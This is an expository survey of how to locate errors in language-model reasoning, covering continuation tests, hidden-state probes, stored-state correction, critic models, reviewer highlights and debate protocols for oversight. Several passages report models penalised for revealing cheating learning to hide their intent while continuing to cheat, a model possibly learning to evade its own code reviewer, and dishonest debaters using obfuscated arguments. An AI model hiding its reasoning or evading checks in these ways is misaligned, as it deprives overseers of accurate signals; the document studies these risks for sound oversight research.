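Some failures may have no decisive step. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, ran continuation tests on two Qwen3 models' wrong answers to hard mathematics problems. They count an answer as recoverable at a given point if the success rate from that point or any later tested point is above 10%.

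More than half of the failures were unrecoverable before the model had written anything. Some of the others became unrecoverable partway through. The rest were recoverable at every point tested.

A critic will usually find a false step in all three kinds of failure, but only the second kind has a point after which the answer could no longer be recovered. That point typically came 70% to 75% of the way through the answer. The success rate was usually already low just before it, so the final drop was small in many of these answers. Subhnil and colleagues also warn that this point can differ from the first invalid step when a long answer revises its own work.

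### What continuation tests cost

Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours of A100 processor time, or about two and a half hours per answer. The answers in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences on average, so testing every sentence in an answer of that length would take about 14,000 continuations. This much computation is practical for studying a few answers but not for training on millions.

Measuring fewer points takes less compute. Subhnil and colleagues used stored results to simulate a search like the one for pivotal tokens. The simulated search measured an average of 6.6 points per answer and came within two steps of the full test's result in 80.4% of cases. But the full test used only 4 to 8 continuations at each point, and a second set of tests with more continuations classified some of the same failures differently.

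Small effects take far more data to detect. The careful student's rate falls only from 73% before the false step to 70% after it. An 80% chance of detecting that drop would require about 3,500 continuations from each point. With 64 from each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 points.

Length limits can also distort the comparison. If the limit applies to the whole answer, a continuation that begins late has fewer tokens left than a fresh attempt. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) notes that the closest earlier comparison between continuing and starting over didn't give both the same token budget.

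### Two errors, or two possible repairs

Testing one change at a time also causes trouble when an answer contains two independent errors. Suppose the student adds the leak and swaps two digits of the volume:

> Net rate: 8 + 2 = 10. Time: 420 / 10 = 42. Answer: 42.

Correcting only the sign and recalculating gives 70 minutes, while correcting only the volume gives 24 minutes. Both answers are still wrong, so neither error is a cause if a cause must be an error whose correction alone would have made the answer right.

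Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this conclusion by allowing other facts to change first. An event is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some set of other changes, subject to conditions that rule out spurious cases. Its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k + 1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has responsibility 1, because one changed vote would reverse the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before any one supporter's vote decides the result, so each has responsibility 1/6. In the tank answer with two errors, each error matters once the other is corrected. Both therefore have responsibility 1/2.

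A continuation test would divide the blame differently. If the researchers correct the sign and let the student continue, it copies the volume again, this time probably correctly. The test therefore assigns nearly all the blame to the wrong sign and almost none to the swapped digits, because after the wrong sign the student was already unlikely to answer correctly. If the student had miscopied the volume first, that error would get the blame instead.

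However, degree of responsibility doesn't distinguish an error from its consequences. In the original tank answer, the wrong sign and the numbers that follow from it all have responsibility 1, because correcting any one of them is enough to reach 40.

It does handle equally small repairs well. The tank function fails when a user enters the leak as 2, and either changing the plus to a minus or entering −2 would fix the result. Both choices therefore have responsibility 1, whichever one a critic happens to mark. (Making both repairs would bring the error back, since 8 − (−2) is 10.)

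Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone believed before acting. Degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all the rifles are equally likely to have the live bullet, all ten have blame 1/10.

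In the tank function, suppose the programmer thought it 90% likely that users would enter the leak as a positive number. The plus sign gives a wrong result in exactly those cases, so the programmer's blame is 0.9. If the user was 90% sure that the function subtracted the leak, the user's blame for entering 2 is 0.1. The two repairs tie on responsibility, but blame favours changing the sign. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement based on what is normal. It could also break the tie if entering leaks as positive numbers is the usual practice.

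Blame also differs from responsibility in the answer with two errors. Suppose the student should have known that a leak reduces the rate, and could expect to copy the volume correctly 99% of the time. The blame for the wrong sign is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.995, although its responsibility was only 1/2. The blame is higher because, when the student wrote the sign, it was almost certain to be the only error.

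It is hard to tell what a language model believed when it wrote a step. The student writes the plus sign with 75% probability, but it may not be 75% confident that adding the leak is right.

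## Errors whose source is not in the written text

A critic can only mark words that the student wrote, so its edits may not show why the student made an error. In the tank answer, the wrong plus sign could come from a slip or from a misread question. If the student took "leaks out at 2" to mean that a second pipe was filling the tank, adding was correct for the problem as it understood it. A minimal edit changes the plus to a minus in both cases. A follow-up question about how much water had leaked out after ten minutes would help distinguish them, because only a student that had misread the original question would be likely to get it wrong.

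Other sources of error leave less trace in the text. In the frying-pan puzzle, the model didn't consider that the ice would melt, so a critic that inserts a sentence about melting marks nothing the model wrote. A student that tracks the water minute by minute and reaches its length limit at line 25 has written 25 true lines and no answer. If the question gives the volume as 50 US gallons and the student writes "50 gallons = 227 litres", it has used the larger imperial gallon without writing down the conversion factor. The critic changes 227 to 189, which looks like correcting a miscalculation. Finally, the student may have recalled the answer 24 from a similar problem and written working that leads to it, so correcting the working might not change the answer.

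### Signs of an error before the first step

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. Without changing the model, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from these numbers.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, used probes on small models they had trained from scratch, so they knew everything the models had seen. A program generated problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. The solutions computed one quantity per sentence and left out any that the question didn't require. Arithmetic was modulo 23, so 17 + 13 = 7, which kept the calculations easy. The harder problems had at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns, far too many for the models to memorise. A program could check every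 step of a solution.

The models solved 99% of new problems like those in training and almost never computed an unnecessary quantity. To test whether the models had identified the necessary quantities in advance, Ye and colleagues cut off the text right after the question and added the name of one quantity. They then trained a linear probe to predict from the last layer whether the answer depended on that quantity. They also trained a small adjustment to the model's input layer because the format was new. To check that the probe wasn't learning the task by itself, they repeated the test on a model with random weights.

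To get more mistakes, the question at the end of each problem was replaced with a different one. In the set built from the largest problems, the probe correctly classified 92.0% of all quantities as necessary or unnecessary. But it correctly classified only 23.6% of the 1,566 unnecessary quantities that the model went on to compute. It classified the other 76.4% as necessary before the model had written its first step. These solutions all had correct final answers, so the result concerns unnecessary steps rather than wrong answers.

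The evidence on wrong answers comes from probes at the ends of sentences within the solution. The typical mistake was to start computing a quantity before the others it depended on. On the largest problems, a probe for whether a quantity was ready to compute was right 98.9% of the time overall, but only 62.5% of the time for the first wrong quantity in a failed solution. Ye and colleagues conclude that such mistakes come mainly from errors in the model's internal state. Yet in most of these cases the probe correctly showed that the quantity wasn't ready. Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by the same team, interprets this as a sign that a model's internal state often reflects a mistake once the model has named the wrong quantity, when it can no longer change what it wrote. Deleting each sentence the probe flagged and letting the model try again made the solutions more accurate.

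### Predicting failure in ordinary models

Probes can also predict failure in models trained on ordinary text. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which a probe applied right after the question predicted success on trivia better than chance but did less well on mathematics.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested probes on nine models' solutions to mathematics problems. They measured how often a probe gave a wrong solution a higher error score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe at the end of the solution scored 0.95. On a smaller set of 89 solutions, a probe at the end of the first step scored 0.79, while a classifier based on the words of that step scored 0.59. The model's stated confidence was little help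 in spotting errors, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

The first-step result is uncertain, with a range of 0.63 to 0.84. The text classifier only weighted words by frequency, so a competent reader might have done better. A probe can also score well just by recognising hard questions, so Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Wrong attempts had higher average error scores in the four models they tabulated, but one difference was tiny, and each model had only 13 to 24 problems with both kinds of attempt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, early in the reasoning, hidden states add little across questions once question difficulty is taken into account, but still help to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

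A probe may also detect only the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe for the final answer did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, but reached 0.857 one token before.

Subhnil and colleagues trained probes on a model's hidden states to find the step after which an answer had become unrecoverable, as determined by continuation tests. No single probe did better than a rule that always guessed a step at the same fraction of the answer's length. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe trained specifically for this task did not beat the rule in any of its ten runs. This may be partly because the labels came from so few continuations, and an average of five probes did beat the rule in one of two set-ups. The hidden states may therefore contain the location, but these probes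 could not extract it reliably.

### Correcting the stored state

While a model writes, it stores numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token. It uses these numbers to compute later tokens, so changing them can change how the model continues even if the existing text stays the same.

*Correcting in Hindsight* (ICML 2026) introduces HEdit, a method that does this during reasoning. HEdit monitors the model's internal activity for signs of confusion or contradiction. When it detects one, it finds the earlier decision where the problem began, makes a small correction to the stored state for that decision, and lets the model resume from there. In the tank answer, the conflict between 24 minutes and the 30 minutes the tank would take to fill without a leak would be a suitable trigger. HEdit would then correct the stored state for the decision to add.

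HEdit adds less than 0.5% to the model's size and almost no computation. It improved accuracy on difficult mathematics tests by 2% to over 10%, depending on the model. These gains show that the corrections help, but they are weaker evidence that HEdit finds the source of an error. Applying the same correction at randomly chosen earlier decisions would test whether it does.

Yuan and colleagues had much less success using internal signals to fix errors. Shifting the hidden states away from the direction associated with error raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. When they used the probe to choose among 12 attempts by the smaller of two models, it picked a right answer 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Blending that model's hidden states equally with those from a correct solution reduced its accuracy from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal reflects errors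 but doesn't cause them. The blending test only weakly supports this, because the borrowed states belonged to different words and could have disrupted any text. HEdit's results suggest that a correction designed for a particular moment can work where these cruder changes failed.

A correction may also have to reach beyond the place where the error began. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) studies what models store while reading a prompt, including conclusions stored at later tokens. In its test, changing one fact in the stored state and nothing else never produced the right decision. Adding a written erratum did, but it required recomputing about 5% to 13% of the stored state. Gupta and Kumar's *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* avoids the problem by discarding part of the stored state. When the model's internal activity abruptly changes direction, the method goes back to an earlier point and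 steers the model as it continues.

### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Minimal edits have a further problem if the model doesn't use its written steps to reach the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early tests that Lanham and colleagues ran on Anthropic's Claude models and published in 2023. They cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or added mistakes, and found that changing a step often didn't change the answer.

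In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a larger version of the test with inserted mistakes. They took solutions that reached the right answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows how often the continuation ended in a wrong answer.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Exam questions (MMLU) | Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
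|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

In the original tests, the mistakes in grade-school mathematics were altered numbers or operations, while those in the other columns were false statements. But difficulty mattered even when the type of mistake was the same. On a harder arithmetic task, altered numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 64.5% of continuations. The automatic labels also overstate the effect on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, human annotators found that Gemma had followed the mistake in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels.

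The DeepSeek model, which is trained to reason at length, was much less likely to follow the mistakes. However, Jia and Mu inserted the mistakes into the steps it wrote after its long reasoning, when it may already have reached an answer.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured individual steps in the long reasoning of newer models. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, asked the model to answer immediately, and recorded the probability $p$ of the answer it had originally given. They did this both with the earlier steps intact and with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is

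$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\,|p_{11} - p_{10}| + |p_{01} - p_{00}|\,\right),$$

where the first subscript is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and the second is 1 if the step itself is.

On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, meaning altering them barely changed the probability of the answer. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Many of the lower-scoring steps seem dispensable, since removing the lower-scoring half largely preserved accuracy.

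But a low score doesn't prove that a step was useless. Because the model has to answer right after the step, the score misses effects that come through later steps. If a student tracks the water in the tank minute by minute, altering line 3 may hardly affect its immediate guess, even though the next 37 lines build on that line. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, which fits this explanation.

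When an answer doesn't depend on the step that a critic edited, the blame map still lists false statements, but it doesn't explain the failure. Suppose the student would have answered 24 regardless of what it wrote before. The plus sign is still wrong, and a person checking the working would want to know that. But if researchers replaced it with a minus sign and let the student continue, the answer would still be 24.

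Jia and Mu's results suggest that this happens less often on problems that are hard for the model, where written steps have more influence and wrong answers are more common. But they tested only solutions that were originally right. A model may be more likely to follow its own mistake, because whatever produced the mistake may also affect the steps after it.

### Whether corrected text is enough for training

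One reply is that a critic used for training doesn't have to find the source. The student's probability of writing a plus sign depends on how it processed the question, so training it to write a minus also changes the weights that did the processing. The correction can then fix a misreading that no one has identified.

Training on the corrections works if fixing the cause is the easiest way for the student to fit them. If every training problem has a leak, the student can learn to write a minus after the first rate without reading the question any better. It will then fail when a second pipe fills the tank. If the training set includes both kinds of problem, this shortcut no longer works, because the student has to distinguish a leak from a filling pipe to choose the right sign.

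*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the reply. An outside model minimally corrects a student model's wrong answers. The method then searches for internal units that can be switched off to make the corrected answers more likely while preserving answers that were already right. Training only the weights of these units, about 1.4% of those searched, raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 80% to 91%. But ordinary fine-tuning came within 3 percentage points of that result, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the faulty units.

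*RESCUE* also points out that training on fixed corrections may not expose everything that goes wrong in a student's own attempts, because a student that writes freely soon departs from the corrected text. The search therefore has a second stage that uses new answers from the student. A comparison method that learned only from fixed texts scored 4 points lower.

Whether a model benefits from seeing corrected mistakes can depend on how it is trained. In Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on solutions in which some steps contained a mistake followed immediately by its correction. These models became more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text, even when about half the steps had a mistake inserted. The researchers didn't need to exclude the wrong steps from training, so they didn't need a blame map to locate them.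 When a model had already trained on error-free solutions, light fine-tuning on the same kind of data brought no significant improvement, but retraining all the weights did help, given enough data.

The reply is weakest when the corrected text leaves out what the student needed to learn, such as the unwritten multiplication in RLMEC's number series. Similarly, if a student recalls an answer and then writes working to match, training on corrected working may fix that question without changing the student's habit of fitting the working to the answer.

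## How a wrong blame map misleads supervision

A student model that trains on a corrected answer may learn the right thing even if the blame map is wrong. People who rely on the map to check an answer, or to decide which tasks to trust a model with, are more easily misled because they see the marks but not the process that produced the error.

### What highlights do to a reader

Suppose the critic made the one-token edit to the tank answer, so a person checking the answer sees only the final 24 highlighted. That number agrees with the line above it. The plus sign isn't highlighted, so the person may assume that the critic checked it and found it correct.

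The QE4PE experiment by Sarti and colleagues shows how highlights affect careful readers. In the main comparison, 24 of its 42 professional translators edited machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. A quarter saw no highlights, and the rest saw highlights from one of three sources: a model trained on human error labels, the translation system's own uncertainty, or the edits of three other translators. The third source is a blame map made from edits, and it marked only text that at least two of the three translators had changed.

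The differences between human-made and automatic highlights were modest, and no kind made translators consistently faster. Among translators working into Italian, those with highlights changed 12% to 16% of the text, and those without changed 5%. Translators with highlights changed 37% of the characters marked by the edit-based highlights, and those without changed 18% of the same characters. Some of the extra edits may have been responses to the highlight rather than to an error. The corresponding figures for Dutch were 26% and 28%, so the effect was absent there. Each condition had only three translators per language, so personal habits could explain much of these results.

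The highlights did help with serious errors. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 of these, for example by removing a negation, and translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them. Yet most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors. Some noticed the highlights missed errors and went back to checking every sentence, including those without highlights.

Less experienced readers may be easier to mislead. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students had up to two minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. Students who saw answers with the supporting facts highlighted were faster than those who saw no highlights (47 seconds on average against 62) and judged right answers slightly better (84% against 79%). But they judged only 55% of wrong answers correctly, against 72% without highlights. These highlights marked support rather than errors, so the result applies only indirectly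 to blame maps, but it suggests that highlighting can make a wrong answer more convincing.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual claims, warns that users may take unhighlighted text to be verified, but it does not measure whether they do. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that participants who missed an error in a model's reasoning trusted the model nearly as much as participants who read reasoning without errors.

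The kind of help also matters. A minimal edit gives the reader a verdict and a replacement but no evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compared several kinds of help for people judging whether sentences were factually accurate. The results below are for 280 sentences about which the AI fact-checker was unsure.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
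|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, the AI's reasoning and its verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Showing participants only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. In a later round, when they had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. For the tank answer, a tool could show the words "leaks out at 2" next to the marked plus sign so that the reader can check the mark.

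### Critics that find bugs and invent others

A critic can also comment on an answer without rewriting it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 at OpenAI to quote passages of code and explain what was wrong with them. It found many more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than the reviewers did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one.

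Reviewers who started from the critic's comments wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone and included fewer invented bugs than the critic did. They often deleted comments but less often added any. The critic may have left little to add, or the reviewers may have looked less closely at code the critic had not commented on. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines, which are the hardest to mark.

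OpenAI has since put a more capable reviewer into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes from outside users a day by October 2025. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The developers deliberately let it miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that often wastes their time. They also warn that teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. This warning matters more because the reviewer comments only when it is fairly confident, which leaves some real bugs unmarked.

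Newer critics still invent faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature family journals. They listed five cases of misquoted or apparently invented text from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. One AI reviewer misquoted a paper and then called its claims incorrect.

Omissions are persistently hard for critics to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were all pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. (Litvak did not count false alarms, so these figures favour systems that flag a lot.) *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same difficulty for lawyers. Nothing in a legal draft indicates a missing precedent, so a reviewer can find the gap only by redoing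 the research. Highlights don't reveal such gaps, and a page with few highlights may discourage the reader from looking for them.

### Counting types of error

An overseer responsible for many answers can't read each one and may rely instead on counts of each type of error. If most of a model's errors are slips, such as copying a number wrongly, a second attempt or an automatic check may be enough. If most are misunderstandings, the overseer should avoid giving the model the kinds of problems it misunderstands.

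The one-token edit of the tank answer changes the stated answer and leaves the working alone, so a program that sorts errors by where the edit falls will count the error as a slip, even though the student misunderstood what a leak does. The consistent repair causes a different problem if the program counts marks. It marks one operation and four numbers as wrong, so a model that made only this mistake would seem to have trouble mainly with numbers.

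Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 wrong answers come from misunderstandings and 40 from slips, and that the critic makes an answer-only edit for half of the misunderstandings. The overseer then counts 30 misunderstandings and 70 slips. In general, if $m$ is the true share of misunderstandings, the counted share is

$$m_{\text{counted}} = m(1 - a) + (1 - m)\,b,$$

where $a$ is the share of misunderstandings counted as slips and $b$ the share of slips counted as misunderstandings. In the example, $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.

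A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. The overseer can correct for it by examining some answers closely to estimate $a$ and $b$, then solving for $m$. But the estimates may not hold for another model. If a second model makes the same mistakes but the critic makes answer-only edits for 80% of that model's misunderstandings, the count falls to 12 and the second model looks much safer than the first.

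The mistake can lead the overseer to choose a remedy that makes the answers worse. Taking the majority answer from three attempts works well for occasional slips. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of the same slip, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the student in the tank problem adds the leak in 75% of its attempts, so the majority of three is wrong 84% of the time.

Totals also depend on what a critic tends to notice. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI and human reviewers' comments on instruction files for AI agents. Formatting accounted for 19.0% of the AI comments and 2.8% of the human comments, while missing content accounted for 5.4% of the AI comments and 24.6% of the human comments. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found a similar difference for 70 research papers. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about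 novelty or the paper as a whole. An overseer who used only the AI comments would conclude that the writers had more trouble with details, and less with substance, than human reviewers thought.

### Removing the sign and leaving the cause

In training, a wrong map can remove the evidence of a fault without removing the fault. The argument runs as follows.

1. The marked words show the fault, but something else produces it, such as a misreading of the question.
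2. A penalty makes those words less probable in similar places.
3. The student can avoid the penalty by losing the fault or by expressing it differently.
4. Both changes reduce the penalty, so training may settle on a different expression if that is easier to learn.
5. The critic then finds fewer words to mark, even though the fault remains.

If the argument holds, a falling number of marks is poor evidence that a student has improved.

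Suppose the student mistakes the leak for a second pipe filling the tank, and training penalises the plus sign. The student might learn to read the question properly, or it might learn to write "Combined rate: 10", which contains no plus sign and still leads to 24.

The fourth premise is the weakest. If a program also checks the final answer against 40, the student still loses reward for the misreading, however it words its working. This protection is strong in mathematics and programming but weaker for tasks such as policy reports, where no program can check whether the conclusion is right. It also fails if the student reaches the right answer for a bad reason. For example, a student that recalls an answer and then invents working to match could learn from the penalties to invent more plausible working.

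In some experiments, researchers penalised models for revealing in their visible reasoning that they were cheating. The models learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Informed teachers create a related risk when they give low scores to words like "wait", because this can remove the sign that a student has noticed its own mistake.

Trębacz and colleagues watch for something similar in code, where the same underlying model writes and reviews. They worry that the model could learn to avoid its own checks. They can't measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by the model and 53% for code written by people, and they conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covers only problems the reviewer raised, and a model that had learned to avoid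 the checks would write bugs that the reviewer doesn't raise.

One reply is that training should correct the first wrong step instead of penalising every marked word, which avoids much of the problem. In the tank answer, this correction leaves the carried-over numbers alone and shows the student the minus sign it should have written, rather than only teaching it to avoid a plus. If the student then continues from the corrected step, it also practises reaching 40 by itself.

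But the first wrong step can be only a symptom of the fault. If the student wrote the plus sign because they misread the question, correcting the sign may leave the misreading in place. The reply also works only if the critic can find the first wrong step, and the gains from Intervention Training depended mostly on what the reference solution added to the replacement.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong without finding the flaw

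Sometimes even a capable and honest critic can't find the error. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020) while testing debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two debaters defend opposing answers before a human judge. One breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other challenges one of these, and they repeat until the disputed claim is simple enough to judge. If the challenger always knows which claim to attack, the judge can catch an error in a huge argument after reading very little of it.

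Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often keep an honest one from locating an error by using an obfuscated argument. Such an argument has many steps, and a few flawed ones are enough to make it invalid. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed, so the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere.

The problem is hard because a dishonest debater can also claim that a long, correct argument contains a flaw they can't locate. Suppose two arguments have 1,000 steps each, and only one argument has a flaw, in a single step. If the judge checks 50 random steps of each, the sound argument passes, and the flawed one passes 95% of the time. If the judge instead rejects every argument in which someone suspects an unlocated flaw, many good arguments will be rejected too.

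For example, a fast test can establish that a 600-digit number is the product of smaller numbers without finding any of them. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but to know which one to attack at every stage, the honest debater would have to factorise the number, which is infeasible if it is the product of two large primes. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate, since the honest debater might convince the judge that claims about factors are unusually hard to check. They were more worried about ordinary physics questions, for which they could build obfuscated arguments in every case they were studying.

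A debater can pick a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then assumes that claim is true and picks another the same way. If the answer is wrong, about five of every ten such claims would be false on average, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

Like the honest debater, a critic that has seen a reference solution may detect that the student's result is wrong but be unable to locate the error in a long answer. If it must return a corrected text anyway, it may change only the final answer, copy the reference or guess which step to change. Each of these edits produces a blame map that looks as definite as a correct one.

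### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer in which the challenger doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The prover divides that subclaim next, and in the last round a person judges the remaining claim directly.

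The prover's reward in that last round is

$$R = g\,(h - p),$$

where $h$ is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the estimator's probability, and $g$ is +1 if the prover said that $p$ was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. Earlier rounds reward the prover in a similar way for predicting inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities. The prover therefore gains by showing where the estimator is wrong, and obfuscation doesn't help it do that.

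Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, and the prover gains almost nothing. The ten probabilities are also a kind of blame map, and their even spread accurately reflects the estimator's uncertainty.

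The guarantee assumes that an honest prover can answer every subclaim it raises, and it also relies on the human judgements in the last round. The estimator needs access to the same abilities as the prover and somewhat more computation. That computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, or about a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few subclaims. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but it does not show that training will find one.

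The most restrictive assumption is stability. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

and the protocol works efficiently only if $\rho$ is small. (A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the earlier definition and the main theorem.) If two thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 20 steps to be right, changing one step at random always reverses it although each step changes only 5% of the time. That makes $\rho$ 20, and the protocol saves nothing over checking every branch.

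Most mathematical solutions are of the second kind. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes objected that stability rules out proofs in which every step must be correct, and that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that an honest prover without a stable argument may lose. A dishonest prover still can't win on average, so the protocol errs toward caution. They suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for the rest.

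Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, improve on this with a simpler protocol. The challenger either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or picks a subclaim at random with carefully chosen probabilities. If the original claim is false, each pick has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of hitting a false subclaim. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of finding the flaw, and about 300 debates find it with 99% probability. This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as a source of answers, with no knowledge of how people reach them. A better-designed debate of the same kind therefore won't remove the problem of sensitive arguments.

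### Checks an overseer can run

The simplest check is to collect several corrections of the same answer and see whether they mark the same place. Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of matching verdicts as a measure of confidence. When people instead judged the sentences where at most 62% of the verdicts matched, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they could also see the AI's evidence. These verdicts were on whole sentences, but an overseer could similarly send an answer to a person when its corrections mark different places.

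Showing a human supervisor the competing corrections may help less than hoped. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. As *SpanUQ* notes, a model can repeat the same false claim in every sample, and voting among edits doesn't separate an error from its consequences. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that extra votes did not make AI judges usable for detecting omissions in clinical notes. Different models' judgments are more independent, as Litvak's pooled result shows, but the models can still miss the same errors. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, three AI reviewers together raised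 only 6.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised and experts had confirmed.

Withholding the reference solution from a critic tests whether a mark depends on the reference's method. In the answer of 37.5 minutes, for example, a critic that has read the net-rate solution may blame the first step, while one that hasn't may blame the last. The overseer has reason to doubt the map if the two critics disagree, and agreement means the mark is at least not an artefact of the reference. A critic without the reference will miss more errors, so it works better as a second opinion than as a replacement. How much it improves accuracy still needs testing.

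A continuation test comes closest to showing whether the marked token caused the wrong answer. The overseer corrects only that token, deletes everything after it and lets the student finish. Ten continuations with each sign are enough for the tank answer, where the result depends almost entirely on the sign. A correction to the final number leaves nothing to continue, so the test can't support it, and the overseer should not count that edit as having located the error. Testing every answer would take too much computation, but a random sample is enough to estimate how often the critic's edits make misunderstandings look like slips. The overseer can learn little from the test on problems the student nearly always fails, as the results from Intervention Training showed.

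Finally, the critic should be able to report that an answer is wrong but that it has not located the error. Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for when a comment is worth making, which also works for marks. Let $p$ be the probability that the mark is right, $S$ the time a correct mark saves, $V$ the time needed to check it and $F$ the further cost of a false one. The mark is worth showing if

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}.$$

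Suppose a correct mark saves 30 minutes, checking any mark takes 5, and a false mark wastes another 10. The critic should then mark a step only if the probability that the error is there exceeds 37.5%. If three steps are equally likely to contain the error, each has at most a one-in-three chance, so the critic should report the error as not located.

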